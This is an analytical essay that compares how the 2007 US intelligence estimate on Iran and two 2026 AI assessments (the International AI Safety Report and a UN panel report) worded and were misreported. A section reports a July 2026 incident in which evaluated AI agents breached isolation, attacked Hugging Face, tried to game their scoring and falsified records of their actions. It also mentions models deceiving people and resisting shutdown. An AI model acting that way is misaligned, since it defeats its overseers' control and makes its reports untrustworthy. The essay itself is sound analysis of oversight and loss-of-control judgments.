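The doubt about the third and fourth judgments comes from the estimate's footnote, where the agencies defined the "nuclear weapons program" as certain kinds of work without mentioning coordination. If a few scientists continued designing a weapon in 2005 on their own initiative, Iran had not completely halted its program under that definition. However, the IAEA wrote of activities "relevant to" a nuclear device, which can include research with other uses, and the agencies had reported in 2007 that Iran was still doing such research. The later findings therefore do not refute the estimate's first clause, but they do show that the NIC and the Energy Department were right to be less confident that the halt covered everything.

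The judgment on covert enrichment has one possible exception, the secret enrichment plant at Fordow, whose construction Iran disclosed in 2009. The footnote counted secret "enrichment-related" work as part of the weapons program, so if construction had begun by mid-2007, the agencies either missed it or thought it too minor to change their view.

The IAEA's findings were only partly independent of the American ones, since much of its information came from member states, very probably including the United States. But Iran confirmed a significant proportion of what the inspectors had heard about the organizations involved, while denying that it had ever had an AMAD Plan or a coordinated effort to build a bomb.

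In 2018 Israel took an archive of nuclear documents out of Iran and presented it as evidence that Iran had kept its weapons effort alive. On May 1 the IAEA (2018) issued a statement repeating its 2015 findings. The disagreement was still unresolved in May 2026, when the Ohio news site Mahoning Matters reported that US agencies and the IAEA believed Iran had halted a warhead effort in 2003, while Israel and some experts contended that it had secretly preserved key parts.

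Both accounts could be true. In 2015, three years before Israel produced the archive, the IAEA had described the program's staff writing up their work in full before clearing out the workshops. They probably expected someone to need it again. With the records and some of the same people, Iran could have resumed work faster than a country starting from nothing. It was therefore a mistake to read "halted" as "abandoned", but the agencies had written in the same sentence that Iran was at least keeping its options open. The judgment that Iran had halted the program would be wrong only if Iran had also continued substantial design work, and the inspectors had found no coordinated effort of that kind.

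### Whether there was a program to halt

Porter thinks the agencies were wrong in the opposite direction. He argues that they had no good evidence of a weapons program before 2003 either, because CIA weapons analysts assumed that one existed unless someone could show otherwise. They had made the same mistake on Iraq.

In one of his examples, Western agencies began in 1990 to intercept orders from Sharif University in Tehran for magnets, vacuum equipment and other items that an enrichment plant could use. The orders carried the telex number of the Physics Research Center, which had ties to the defense ministry, and analysts took them as evidence of a military program. In 2007 and 2008 Iran gave the IAEA documents showing that university departments had requested the items, and inspectors found the equipment in use there.

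Porter also thinks someone forged a set of documents that the CIA obtained in 2004, supposedly from a stolen Iranian laptop. The 2005 estimate relied heavily on the documents, which included studies for fitting what looked like a nuclear warhead to a missile. Karsten Voigt, a former German official, said that German intelligence had received them from a member of an armed Iranian opposition group and considered him a doubtful source. Porter found serious technical errors in the documents, including in a process for converting uranium.

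In 2015 the IAEA also found poor engineering, calling a design for producing uranium salts, apparently the same process, "technically flawed" and worse than what Iran already had in its declared program. But it found its information credible overall, because a wide variety of independent sources agreed on the people, the dates and the technical content. Bad drawings could come from a forger, or from a small secret team without access to the country's best engineers. Porter wrote before the 2015 assessment, so he could not consider what Iran later confirmed.

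Porter's case against the new intelligence of 2007 is weaker. He notes that officials told reporters a lot about their sources but not what the intercepted Iranians had said about weapons, and he infers that their words were ambiguous. He cites his interview with Fingar, who said he had personally dissented from the "high confidence" that the halt "had embraced all aspects of the program". Porter argues that Fingar would have had no such doubts if the intercepts had clearly referred to a government program. But Fingar could have been sure that a program existed and still doubted that the order to stop reached every part of it.

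Fingar made a more damaging admission in the same interview, saying that the new information should have led to "a real deep rethink" of Iran's intentions, but the team had spent weeks examining whether Iran was deceiving it and the deadline was close. The team never properly analyzed, for example, whether the halt had something to do with Saddam Hussein. Yet the agencies had claimed high confidence that pressure caused the halt. The IAEA investigated what Iran had done, not why it stopped, so there is still little public evidence for this part of the first judgment.

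### 2025

The agencies reported much the same view of Iran for years. Under President Joe Biden, they judged that Iran was not pursuing nuclear weapons at the time but had increased activities that could help it make them, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Assessment Says Iran Not Currently Developing Nuclear Weapons*. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, Trump's director of national intelligence, told senators that Iran "is not building a nuclear weapon". She added that the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, "has not authorized the nuclear weapons program that he suspended in 2003" (Roll Call, 2026).

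"Suspended" is a better word than "halted" because it suggests that the pause may end. But the new sentence also made the judgment depend on the will of one man, Ali Khamenei, who was then 85. The Antiwar.com article *US Intelligence Says Iran Is 'Not Building a Nuclear Weapon'* described the suspension as a 2003 religious ruling that banned nuclear weapons, which is more than Gabbard had claimed. She had also testified that Iran had more enriched uranium than any country without nuclear weapons had ever had.

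In June, Trump dismissed Gabbard's assessment, saying "She's wrong." She replied that she and the president were saying "the same thing", as *Trump, Gabbard Comments on Iran Nuclear Capability* (2025) reports. They could in principle have been answering different questions, because a country can be close to having a bomb without having decided to build one. CBS News' *One U.S. report assessed Iran was 3 to 8 months from nuclear* describes an intelligence summary written for the Joint Chiefs of Staff on the day Trump ordered the strikes. A US agency judged that Iran could build a nuclear device in three to eight months if nothing went wrong, but saw no indication that it had decided to do so. Trump could have accepted both parts of that assessment and still argued for a strike, but he rejected the agencies' judgment.

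On June 22, 2025, American forces struck nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Esfahan. Bush had felt unable to justify such an attack after the 2007 estimate, but Trump ordered one three months after his intelligence director told the Senate that Iran was not building a weapon. Such a judgment therefore did not by itself prevent an attack. The 2007 estimate constrained Bush because he did not feel able to contradict his agencies in public after the mistakes over Iraq. Iran was also much closer to a bomb in 2025 than in 2007, so a president had a stronger case for acting regardless of Iran's intentions.

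A dispute about the damage followed within days, when someone leaked an early Defense Intelligence Agency assessment that the strikes had delayed Iran by only a few months. According to Fortune (2025), the analysts thought that Iran's centrifuges were largely intact and that it had moved at least some of its highly enriched uranium before the strikes. At Fordow, the bombs had collapsed the entrance but had not destroyed the underground structure. Fortune also reported that Trump insisted the program was "completely and fully obliterated" and that Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth called the assessment "preliminary" and "low confidence". According to Just Security's *Intelligence Implications of the Shifting Iran Strike Narrative*, Hegseth cited CIA, Israeli and international reports that the strikes had set Iran back by years.

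If the analysts did attach low confidence to the assessment, Hegseth was right to mention it. But thin evidence meant that the true damage could have been greater or smaller than they estimated, and Hegseth used the phrase as a reason to believe it was greater. The administration could dismiss the assessment fairly easily because it was leaked. Bush couldn't do that in 2007, since he had published the key judgments himself.

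### 2026

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, and killed Khamenei that day. On March 3, the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said there was no evidence that Iran was building a bomb. The next day, Trump told congressional leaders that Iran would have had a nuclear weapon "within two weeks" if the two countries had not attacked.

Gabbard presented the agencies' annual threat assessment to the Senate on March 18. By then three official descriptions of what Iran had been doing before the war were in circulation:

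- In the written assessment, the ODNI (2026), Gabbard's office, stated that Iran "was intending to try to recover" from the damage to its nuclear facilities.
- In her prepared testimony, quoted by Hall and Schneid (2026), in *Gabbard Says Iran Did Not Rebuild Nuclear Program After 2025 Strikes*, she wrote that Iran had made "no efforts" to rebuild its ability to enrich uranium.
- In the speech she actually gave, published as Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, she said that Iran "was trying to recover from the severe damage".

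These statements can be reconciled if Iran was repairing something other than its enrichment plants, or only meant to repair them. The sentence about "no efforts" contradicted Trump most directly, and Gabbard skipped it when she spoke. Senator Mark Warner asked whether she had skipped it because of the president's claim that the threat was imminent, and she answered that time was running long. Warner could ask because he had the written text and could compare it with what she said, which is the kind of comparison Hadley had feared in 2007.

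All three descriptions concern Iran's nuclear facilities. In her speech, Gabbard did not mention the 2003 suspension or say whether Iran had since decided to build a weapon. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked if the agencies had assessed that Iran posed an imminent nuclear threat, she said only the president could determine that. Specialists consulted for *Gabbard says president, not intelligence community, determines imminent threats. Is that true?* (Jacobson, 2026) thought making such assessments was central to her job.

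Treverton, a former NIC chairman, concluded in *How the National Security Council typically functions* (2026) that the agencies had played no part in the decision to go to war. He did not mention the 2007 estimate, although he had written the CIA's case study of it. *Missing Intelligence*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, also found that American intelligence had little influence on the White House. The complaint in 2026 was that policymakers were not listening to the agencies, whereas many people had accused the analysts who wrote the 2007 estimate of making policy themselves.

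The agencies also estimated that Iran would need far longer than Trump's two weeks to build a weapon. Slattery, Landay and Banco (2026), in *US Intelligence Indicates Limited New Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program, Sources Say*, reported in May that the estimate was still about a year, as it had been since the summer of 2025.

Gabbard's March 2025 statement no longer applies because it was about a decision by Khamenei, whose son Mojtaba has since succeeded him. The agencies warned in 2007 that Iran's leaders could always reverse a decision to forgo nuclear weapons, and Mojtaba may want to do so. ABC News' *Gabbard doubles down on deferring to Trump* (2026) reports that the day after her Senate testimony, Gabbard acknowledged that he was more hardline than his father.

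In July, Ynetnews summarized a New York Times report that US intelligence believed Mojtaba Khamenei was far more interested in obtaining nuclear weapons than his father had been, and that he wanted a warhead small enough for a long-range missile. The Times added that such a conclusion could help justify an escalation of the war, which Trump was discussing with senior officials that evening. The officials who described the assessment cautioned that much of the intelligence predated the war. The assessment concerned what Khamenei wanted and left open whether Iran had resumed work on a weapon.

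## The International AI Safety Report of 2026

The second edition of the International AI Safety Report came out on February 3, 2026. Some press coverage and some of the writers' own publicity described the report as backed by about thirty countries, although no government had agreed to its wording. In the case of the Iran estimate, sixteen American intelligence agencies agreed on the wording, and those with reservations recorded them in the key judgments.

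At a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, governments asked for a shared account of the evidence on advanced AI, and the British government commissioned the report. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind chatbots and AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on a computer with little supervision). The first edition appeared in January 2025. AI then changed so quickly that the writers issued two interim updates before the second edition.

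### Who wrote it and who backed it

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who won the Turing Award, chairs the report. He also co-chairs a similar United Nations panel, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). According to the second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), a writing team of just over 30 people jointly had full discretion over the content. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute and at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, ran the secretariat.

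Governments took part through an Expert Advisory Panel, whose members they nominated. The panel reviewed a draft and, according to the list of contributors, "provided technical feedback only". The chair has ultimate responsibility for the text, but a disclaimer states that the report does not necessarily represent his views, those of anyone in the writing or advisory groups, or those of the governments that supported it.

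This makes the report a different kind of document from a national intelligence estimate. A small team wrote it by synthesizing published research, with a lot of advice. The writers took up reviewers' comments "where appropriate", so a reader can't tell whether a panel member from China or France disputed any sentences, or which ones.

The publicity was less careful about authorship. In PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the chair's office described the report as "authored by" more than 100 independent experts and "backed by" the advisory panel. That figure includes the panel and other advisers as well as the writers. The confusion was already in the report, where the executive summary credits the 100 experts with "guidance" but the introduction puts them all in "the writing team".

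The number of countries has a similar problem. The report lists 29 countries that nominated panel members, along with the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. The list passes 30 only if those three bodies are counted, so the report usually refers to "countries and international organisations". *AI Safety Report 2026*, published by the German technology site heise online, counted the organisations as countries and referred to over 100 experts "from more than 30 countries".

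Bengio and his two lead writers, Clare and Prunkl, went further than the press release in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an opinion piece about the first interim update. They claimed the "backing of 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD". The phrase is defensible, since those governments had supported the project and sent it experts. But "backing" can also mean agreement, and a minister who hears that thirty countries back a report will probably assume that they accept its contents. Critics of the Iran estimate complained that its first sentence overstated a finding, whereas this phrase overstated who endorsed the findings.

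### The United States stays out

The United States had supported the first edition, which named its Department of Commerce, but did not back the second. Bengio confirmed in February 2026 that American officials had given feedback on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. The Commerce Department did not answer a reporter's question about the decision.

Two explanations seemed obvious at the time. American officials might have objected to something in the report, or the government might have been leaving international projects in general, as it had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January. No official explanation has since become public. The second requires fewer assumptions, because those other withdrawals had nothing to do with AI, but it is still a guess.

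The refusal also complicates the disclaimer. If a government's support implied nothing about the content, the United States would have had little reason to withhold it. American officials evidently thought their name on the report would mean something, and the governments that left their names on it presumably thought so too.

In the Iran estimate, the State Department's analysts said which date they disagreed with and why, so readers could weigh their reasons. The United States, home to most leading AI companies, is absent from the AI report, and readers can't tell from that whether it disputes the evidence on cyberattacks, the passage on loss of control, or nothing in the report. Bengio said that greater consensus around the world would have been better, though the report did not depend on American support.

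### Three headline judgments

The report's executive summary uses short headings, each followed by several paragraphs of detail, rather than a single opening sentence like the one about Tehran in the 2007 estimate. The coverage focused mainly on three of the report's judgments.

The report's first headline judgment is that capabilities "are improving rapidly but unevenly". The qualification is in the heading itself, so it is hard to leave out when quoting the judgment. The report calls AI performance "jagged" because leading systems answer expert science questions yet fail to count the objects in a picture. It also warns of an "evaluation gap", in which tests done before a model's release tend to overstate how useful it will be in real work. It commits to very little about the future, saying that progress between now and 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its current rate or speed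 up dramatically.

The second is that technical safeguards "are improving but still show significant limitations". For example, users now find it harder to get harmful answers out of a model, but they sometimes still succeed by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Both the improvement and the limitations matter to a policymaker, because safeguards that improve more slowly than the models they restrain could leave people less safe each year. Bengio told the AI news site Transformer, in *Yoshua Bengio*, that this was happening. In its headline, heise online reported only that existing safety practices "are insufficient". That is a fair summary of Bengio's opinion, but it omits the improvement that he and his colleagues had reported.

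The third judgment is about loss of control, which the executive summary defines as AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The next sentence begins, "Current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks", and continues with a warning that these systems are improving in relevant areas such as working on their own.

Here the report avoids the worst fault of the 2007 estimate by defining its scope in the main text, immediately before the judgment that depends on it, rather than in a footnote. One exclusion does appear in a footnote, in the chapter on risks. The section on loss of control covers only "active" scenarios, in which AI systems themselves undermine human control, and leaves out "passive" ones, in which people gradually hand over so many decisions that they no longer have control in practice.

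Readers of news coverage could still miss the judgment that the AI systems of the day could not cause a loss of control. The article on heise online said that AI systems had got better at operating autonomously, "although the risk of loss of control still exists". That isn't exactly false, since the International AI Safety Report says that future systems may pose this risk, but it leaves out the judgment about current ones. Most of the errors about Iran in 2007 made the country look less dangerous than the agencies had said, while this one made AI look more dangerous than the report had.

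### Words for likelihood

The Iran estimate included a box explaining its likelihood words and confidence levels. The AI report's opening pages and executive summary do not, though the report uses the same vocabulary. It says that AI "will likely automate" many cognitive tasks and that safety measures "will likely fail to prevent" some incidents, but readers have to guess whether "likely" means 60 percent or 95 percent.

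"Plausible" is even less informative. The report applies it equally to a slowdown, a continuation and a sharp acceleration, which can't all happen at once, so the word means only that the report doesn't rule out any of them. The report also states that experts disagree on which is most likely.

In the 2007 box, the agencies reserved "we cannot rule out" for something improbable that would be serious if true. According to the AI report, several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests "could not rule out" that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Here the phrase means only that the tests were inconclusive, but an official used to reading intelligence could easily take it to mean that such help is improbable.

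Bengio, Clare and Prunkl themselves confused likelihood with confidence in their opinion piece. They wrote that the UK National Cyber Security Centre assessed "with 95-100% confidence" that AI would make cybercrime more effective by 2027. In British intelligence assessments, 95 to 100 percent is the likelihood range for "almost certain", not a confidence level. No harm from the mistake has been recorded, but the three were in charge of the next report's wording.

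The lack of a scale matters least for loss of control, because the report doesn't estimate its likelihood. It says that some experts find such scenarios implausible, while others think them likely enough to deserve attention because the outcomes could be as severe as human extinction. On this question, the report describes a disagreement rather than a consensus, alongside a firm statement about current systems.

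### Recommendations that nobody made

The International AI Safety Report of 2026 states near the front that it "does not make specific policy recommendations", and the clearest misreading of it is that it does make them. The International Institute for Sustainable Development told its readers that the report "recommends layering multiple approaches" to managing risk and "calls for" stronger critical infrastructure, tools for detecting AI-generated content and better institutions. The article on heise online also said the report called for these things.

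The sentences behind these claims are all descriptive. One heading reads "Layering multiple approaches offers more robust risk management", and the report gives infrastructure and detection tools as examples of measures that help a society absorb shocks. By contrast, Transformer correctly wrote that the report offered no specific policy recommendations.

The journalists deserve little blame. People who hear a panel of experts call one approach more robust than another will take it as advice, and the word "specific" in the disclaimer leaves room for general advice. Bengio encouraged this reading when he told Transformer that the slow progress on safeguards "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers".

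The misreading also had little effect. Layered safeguards are among the least controversial ideas in AI policy, and no government is known to have adopted or rejected a measure because it thought the report had recommended it. If the misreading mattered to anyone, it was to governments that had joined on the understanding that the report would not make policy recommendations.

### From half an hour to 27 hours

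The International AI Safety Report of 2026 covers evidence published before December 2025, so parts of it were a little old when it appeared, and some were badly out of date by the end of 2026. The clearest example is its figure for what AI agents can do in software, which also shows how easily people quote a number without its definition.

The International AI Safety Report of 2026 says in its list of key developments that agents can now "reliably" do some programming tasks that take a person around 30 minutes, up from less than 10 minutes a year before. Its press release gave the figure as "multiple hours". Both figures come from the same line of research by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do.

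METR gives skilled people and AI agents the same tasks, most of them in software, and records how long the people take. It then fits a curve for each agent showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50 or 80 percent. The 80 percent horizon is always shorter, because an agent succeeds that often only on easier tasks. The body of the report gives both figures. The chair's office evidently used the 50 percent figure without saying so.

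| Where the figure appears | Date | Success rate | Length of task for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report, key developments | February 2026 | "Reliably" (about 80 percent) | About half an hour |
| Report, chapter on capabilities | February 2026 | 80 percent | 25 minutes |
| Report, chapter on capabilities | February 2026 | 50 percent | Just over two hours |
| Press release | February 2026 | Not given | "Multiple hours" |
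| METR's update | November 2026 | 50 percent | Up to 27 hours |

The last row comes from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of November 20. Someone who set its 27 hours beside the report's half hour would conclude that the horizon had grown more than fiftyfold in nine months. But the two figures use different success rates. METR put the 50 percent horizon of GPT-5, a leading model of August 2025, at about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and

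27 hours ÷ 2.28 hours ≈ 12.

So the like-for-like growth is about twelvefold over fifteen months. In the report, the 50 percent horizon was about five and a half times the 80 percent horizon. If that ratio still held in November 2026, then at a rough guess, agents that completed 27-hour tasks half the time would complete tasks of about five hours 80 percent of the time.

Even a twelvefold rise is much larger than the report's trend implied. The report used METR's finding that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, GPT-5's 2 hours and 17 minutes would have become about 10 hours by November 2026. Five days before the report came out, METR (2026) re-estimated the trend with more tasks and again got seven months for the whole period since 2019. Progress sped up afterward, and Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

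The report also includes a table of things that most experts agreed AI could not do, including carrying out multi-day projects independently. Twenty-seven hours of skilled work is more than three eight-hour days, so in November agents could complete multi-day software tasks with checkable answers about half the time. In February, the table had listed this as beyond AI.

The trend is more trustworthy than the exact number. METR warned on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its older set of tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours. The November figure comes from new and harder tasks, so the comparison with GPT-5 is not exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent however the analysis was done. The horizons could be off by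 a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human completion times contained a large systematic error, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

Equal multiples may not mean equal progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for an AI as tasks that take them 30. Above half an hour, difficulty rises steadily with length. The report's "half an hour, up from under 10 minutes" falls within the range where difficulty barely changes, so that tripling was a smaller step than it looks. The growth since then has been above half an hour, where longer tasks are distinctly harder.

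Later evidence has supported the report's qualifications better than its number. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who had belonged to the report's writing group, said he was not surprised. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google had published on their own research. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These findings match the unevenness and the evaluation gap that Bengio's team had described.

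METR's measure is also easy to misunderstand. The article in Newsroom America noted that people often misinterpret METR's chart, and in the same paragraph gave the original chart's doubling time as four months, when METR had reported seven. The AI report makes a more consequential error in its section on loss of control, where it says that "the time horizons on which agents can autonomously operate" have been doubling every seven months. On its page, METR answers "No" to the question of whether the time horizon is how long agents can operate autonomously. The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. How long an agent can work without supervision is a separate question that matters more for loss of control.

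### The break-in of July 2026

Five months after the report appeared, an incident at OpenAI severely tested the report's judgment on loss of control. OpenAI was evaluating the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. Between July 8 and July 13, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorized channel. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

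These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which METR published in August. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They warned that their data missed a small part of the activity, and that they needed AI tools, which were often unreliable, to read most of the rest.

The agents were trying to cheat on the evaluation. Early reports, such as one in The Decoder, gave OpenAI's account that the agents had broken in to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main aim was to find out how the evaluation was scored. They also found that agents had researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and had made small falsifications in about 7 percent of the records examined.

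In everyday speech, this was a loss of control. In the Center for AI Safety newsletter *AISN #79*, Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) wrote about "rogue" agents and reported that members of Congress were demanding urgent action. The report's definition is stricter and has two parts.

The first part is that AI systems operate outside anyone's control. For several days, hundreds of agents did things that OpenAI had tried to prevent, in breach of the isolation meant to contain them. That comes close to being outside anyone's control, although OpenAI had started the agents and they were still working, in their way, on the tasks it had given them.

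The second part is that there is no clear path to regaining control or, in the risk chapter's longer version, that regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". The July incident does not meet this part. Activity peaked on July 11, fell after many agents' runs ended on July 12, and had nearly stopped by the end of July 13. The investigators did not know why so many runs had ended at about the same time, so their account doesn't show that anyone deliberately took back control. But nothing in the investigation suggests that agents tried to keep themselves going after their runs ended. Agents later also compromised some of OpenAI's own infrastructure, but that episode was outside the investigators' remit.

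By the report's definition, the break-in was not a loss of control, so it does not refute the report's statement that current systems lack the capabilities for one. The word "current" is a bigger problem, because the report does not give a date for this judgment. The American agencies did give one for their judgment that Iran had not restarted its program, writing "as of mid-2007". The AI report's judgment rests on evidence from before December 2025, and at least one of the models involved in July was an internal OpenAI system that the public had never seen. Anyone who quoted the statement that summer as a description of current systems would have been applying it to models its writers knew nothing about. There is no documented case of anyone using it to play down the break-in.

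The reasons given for the judgment about loss of control have aged worse than the judgment itself. The International AI Safety Report of 2026 said that researchers had seen rudimentary forms of the relevant behavior in laboratories, and that agents lost track of their progress on longer tasks. It said that a loss of control would require systems to combine several capabilities over extended periods and in real-world environments, and that "this level of integration and robustness is beyond current systems".

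By July, agents were dividing work among hundreds of other agents, hiding some of their actions and attacking a real company over several days. They were not especially robust, and much of their effort went into defeating a check on their records that they expected the scoring system to make. As the investigators understood it, OpenAI had never put that check in place. But the agents had combined planning, delegation and evasion of oversight outside a laboratory, which the report had described five months earlier as out of reach.

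## The United Nations panel's preliminary report on AI of July 2026

On July 1, 2026, a United Nations panel of 40 experts reported that there was no scientific guarantee that AI agents would obey instructions. A week later, OpenAI's agents began the activity that led to the attack on Hugging Face. The panel wrote for the public from the start, and its two chairs chose the headlines themselves. The American officials who presented the Iran estimate in 2007 lacked these advantages because they were explaining key judgments that the agencies had written for readers with security clearances. Even so, one of the panel's chairs described the finding about AI agents in much more alarming terms than the panel had.

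### The panel and its mandate

The UN General Assembly created the panel in August 2025, together with the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum where governments discuss policy. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes its task as summarizing existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI in an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It is not allowed to cover military uses.

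The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 for three years, and they serve as individuals. They come from 37 countries, according to Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded. Two are from the United States and two from China. Their elected co-chairs are Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

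The members first met in March and wrote the report in "about a month and a half", according to Ressa. By comparison, the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, takes six to seven years over an assessment and uses the time for extensive review of drafts, according to CFR's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Bengio explained the AI panel's procedure to the General Assembly on June 19, in the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). The members split into seven working groups and met in person in Madrid in April. An editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, made urgent decisions about the text. He said wider consultation with outside experts would come later.

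In a disclaimer, the panel claims "a broad consensus among its members" but adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". The panel recorded no dissents, so readers can't tell whether 39 members or only 25 accept the sentence about AI agents.

When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members, Britain's representative urged them to agree on how they would manage differences of opinion and to publish the procedure, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The panel's preliminary report lists its meetings but gives no rule for what counts as consensus.

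### From a missing guarantee to catastrophic harm

The panel wrote in its executive summary that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", and that evidence is accumulating of cases in which they already do. The lack of a guarantee doesn't show how large the risk is, since it is consistent with a risk of one in a million or one in two. Nobody can guarantee that an airliner won't crash, but people still fly because they know crashes are rare. The evidence of actual violations is more informative for policymakers.

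The panel's references for this finding are rather weak. In the summary, the panel describes reliable methods of controlling highly autonomous systems as "lacking" and gives no reference. In the governance chapter, it writes that they "remain underdeveloped", which leaves room for methods that partly work, and cites only *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues on designing AI that accepts correction, which long predates agents like today's. For the statement that models lie and cheat to avoid being shut down, the panel cites a 2024 survey of AI deception. Neither source can show how the systems of 2026 behave. The finding was nevertheless sound, as became clear a week later when OpenAI's agents got around the isolation meant to contain them.

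At the launch, Ressa gave reporters three headlines: "pace is not slowing, the power is concentrating, and control is not guaranteed." (Remarks from the launch come from an automatic United Nations transcript, which contains errors.) She stayed close to the text on control, saying that no expert could promise that the most advanced systems would do as instructed and mentioning laboratory tests in which systems had deceived people and resisted being shut down. She and Bengio both said that progress was accelerating. The panel had written the same in one place, but "potentially accelerating" in another and "in some areas accelerating" in a third. Bengio also said that AI companies' progress could stall the following month.

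The big change was in the press release that the United Nations (2026) issued that day, in which Bengio said that science "cannot guarantee that as capabilities continue to increase, AI will not cause catastrophic harm". He added that the harm could come from AI acting on its own or from malicious users. The panel had said that nobody could guarantee that agents would obey, but catastrophe is a far graver outcome than disobedience and can happen even if every agent obeys.

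Bengio's sentence follows from the report. Elsewhere in the summary, the panel wrote that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and in the chapter on agents it referred to systems "with a potential for catastrophic harm". If a catastrophe is possible, nobody can guarantee that it won't happen. But his sentence conveys no more than the word "may" and sounds much worse. He also introduced it with the growing evidence of deceptive behavior, which is a good reason to distrust safety tests but doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is.

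Ressa went further still in the press release, referring to risks "to our species". The panel's first example of how a catastrophe might happen was less dramatic and involved novices using AI for fraud, hacking, disinformation or biotechnology. The panel listed the actual extent of the risk from biological and chemical weapons among the things that science does not yet understand well.

The chairs also published their own letter with the report. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, quotes them as writing that humans "do not control these systems". If they meant it literally, this is the least defensible version of the claim, because having no guarantee of control is different from having no control. In June, for example, the US government had ordered Anthropic to disable two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and they stayed off worldwide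 for 18 days.

Journalists could choose from all of these versions. Rudaw, a Kurdish broadcaster, reported that there was no scientific guarantee that AI would "remain under human control". That is a larger claim than the panel's, because an AI system could ignore an instruction and still be under human control, just as an employee can ignore an instruction without the employer losing control of the company. The UN's own news service ran the starkest headline, in a story that Global Issues reposted as *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026).

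| Version | What nobody can guarantee | Change from the panel's wording |
|---|---|---|
| The panel's summary | That AI agents will not violate instructions | None |
| Ressa at the briefing | That the most advanced systems will do as instructed | Very little |
| Bengio in the press release | That AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities increase | A much graver outcome, which can also come from misuse |
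| Rudaw | That AI will remain under human control | Disobedience by agents becomes loss of control over AI |
| Global Issues, headline | No mention of a guarantee | A missing guarantee becomes a warning of "catastrophic harm" |

The evidence in the report best supports the panel's own sentence and Ressa's paraphrase of it. The evidence supports only the claim that catastrophic harm is possible, and the panel did not estimate how likely it is.

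Other outlets were more restrained. The Standard put both benefits and risks in its headline, *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, and attributed the remark about deceptive behavior to Bengio. China Daily (2026) opened with the panel's neutral description of its work, and Inter Press Service's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026) led with the slowness of regulation. These are only a handful of stories, but they led with different points, whereas in 2007 nearly every outlet led with the halt.

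### The floor and the center

Ressa told reporters that they were receiving "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She had used the same phrase to the General Assembly twelve days earlier, after warning that "consensus has a cost". She argued that 40 scientists who have to agree move toward the center rather than toward the most alarming claim, and that the most contested findings need the most evidence. The findings that remain, in her account, are therefore "the minimum we all agree on".

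This is partly right. A committee probably drops its most frightening claims, but it also drops its most reassuring ones. If some members thought that agents were easier to control than the summary suggests, the negotiation would have removed their view too. The report also can't be the minimum that all 40 members agree on, because according to the disclaimer no member has to endorse every point.

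The phrase matters because readers who hear "floor" will assume that the truth is worse than the text. They will feel entitled to treat every finding as an understatement, although the panel never described its findings that way.

### "Do not wait"

The United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026) records that Secretary-General António Guterres introduced the report and drew "a single lesson" from it, that the more AI advances without shared rules, the less say governments and people will have. He therefore told governments, "Do not wait." He also said, "The science is here." He then left the room, saying he did so out of respect for the panel's independence.

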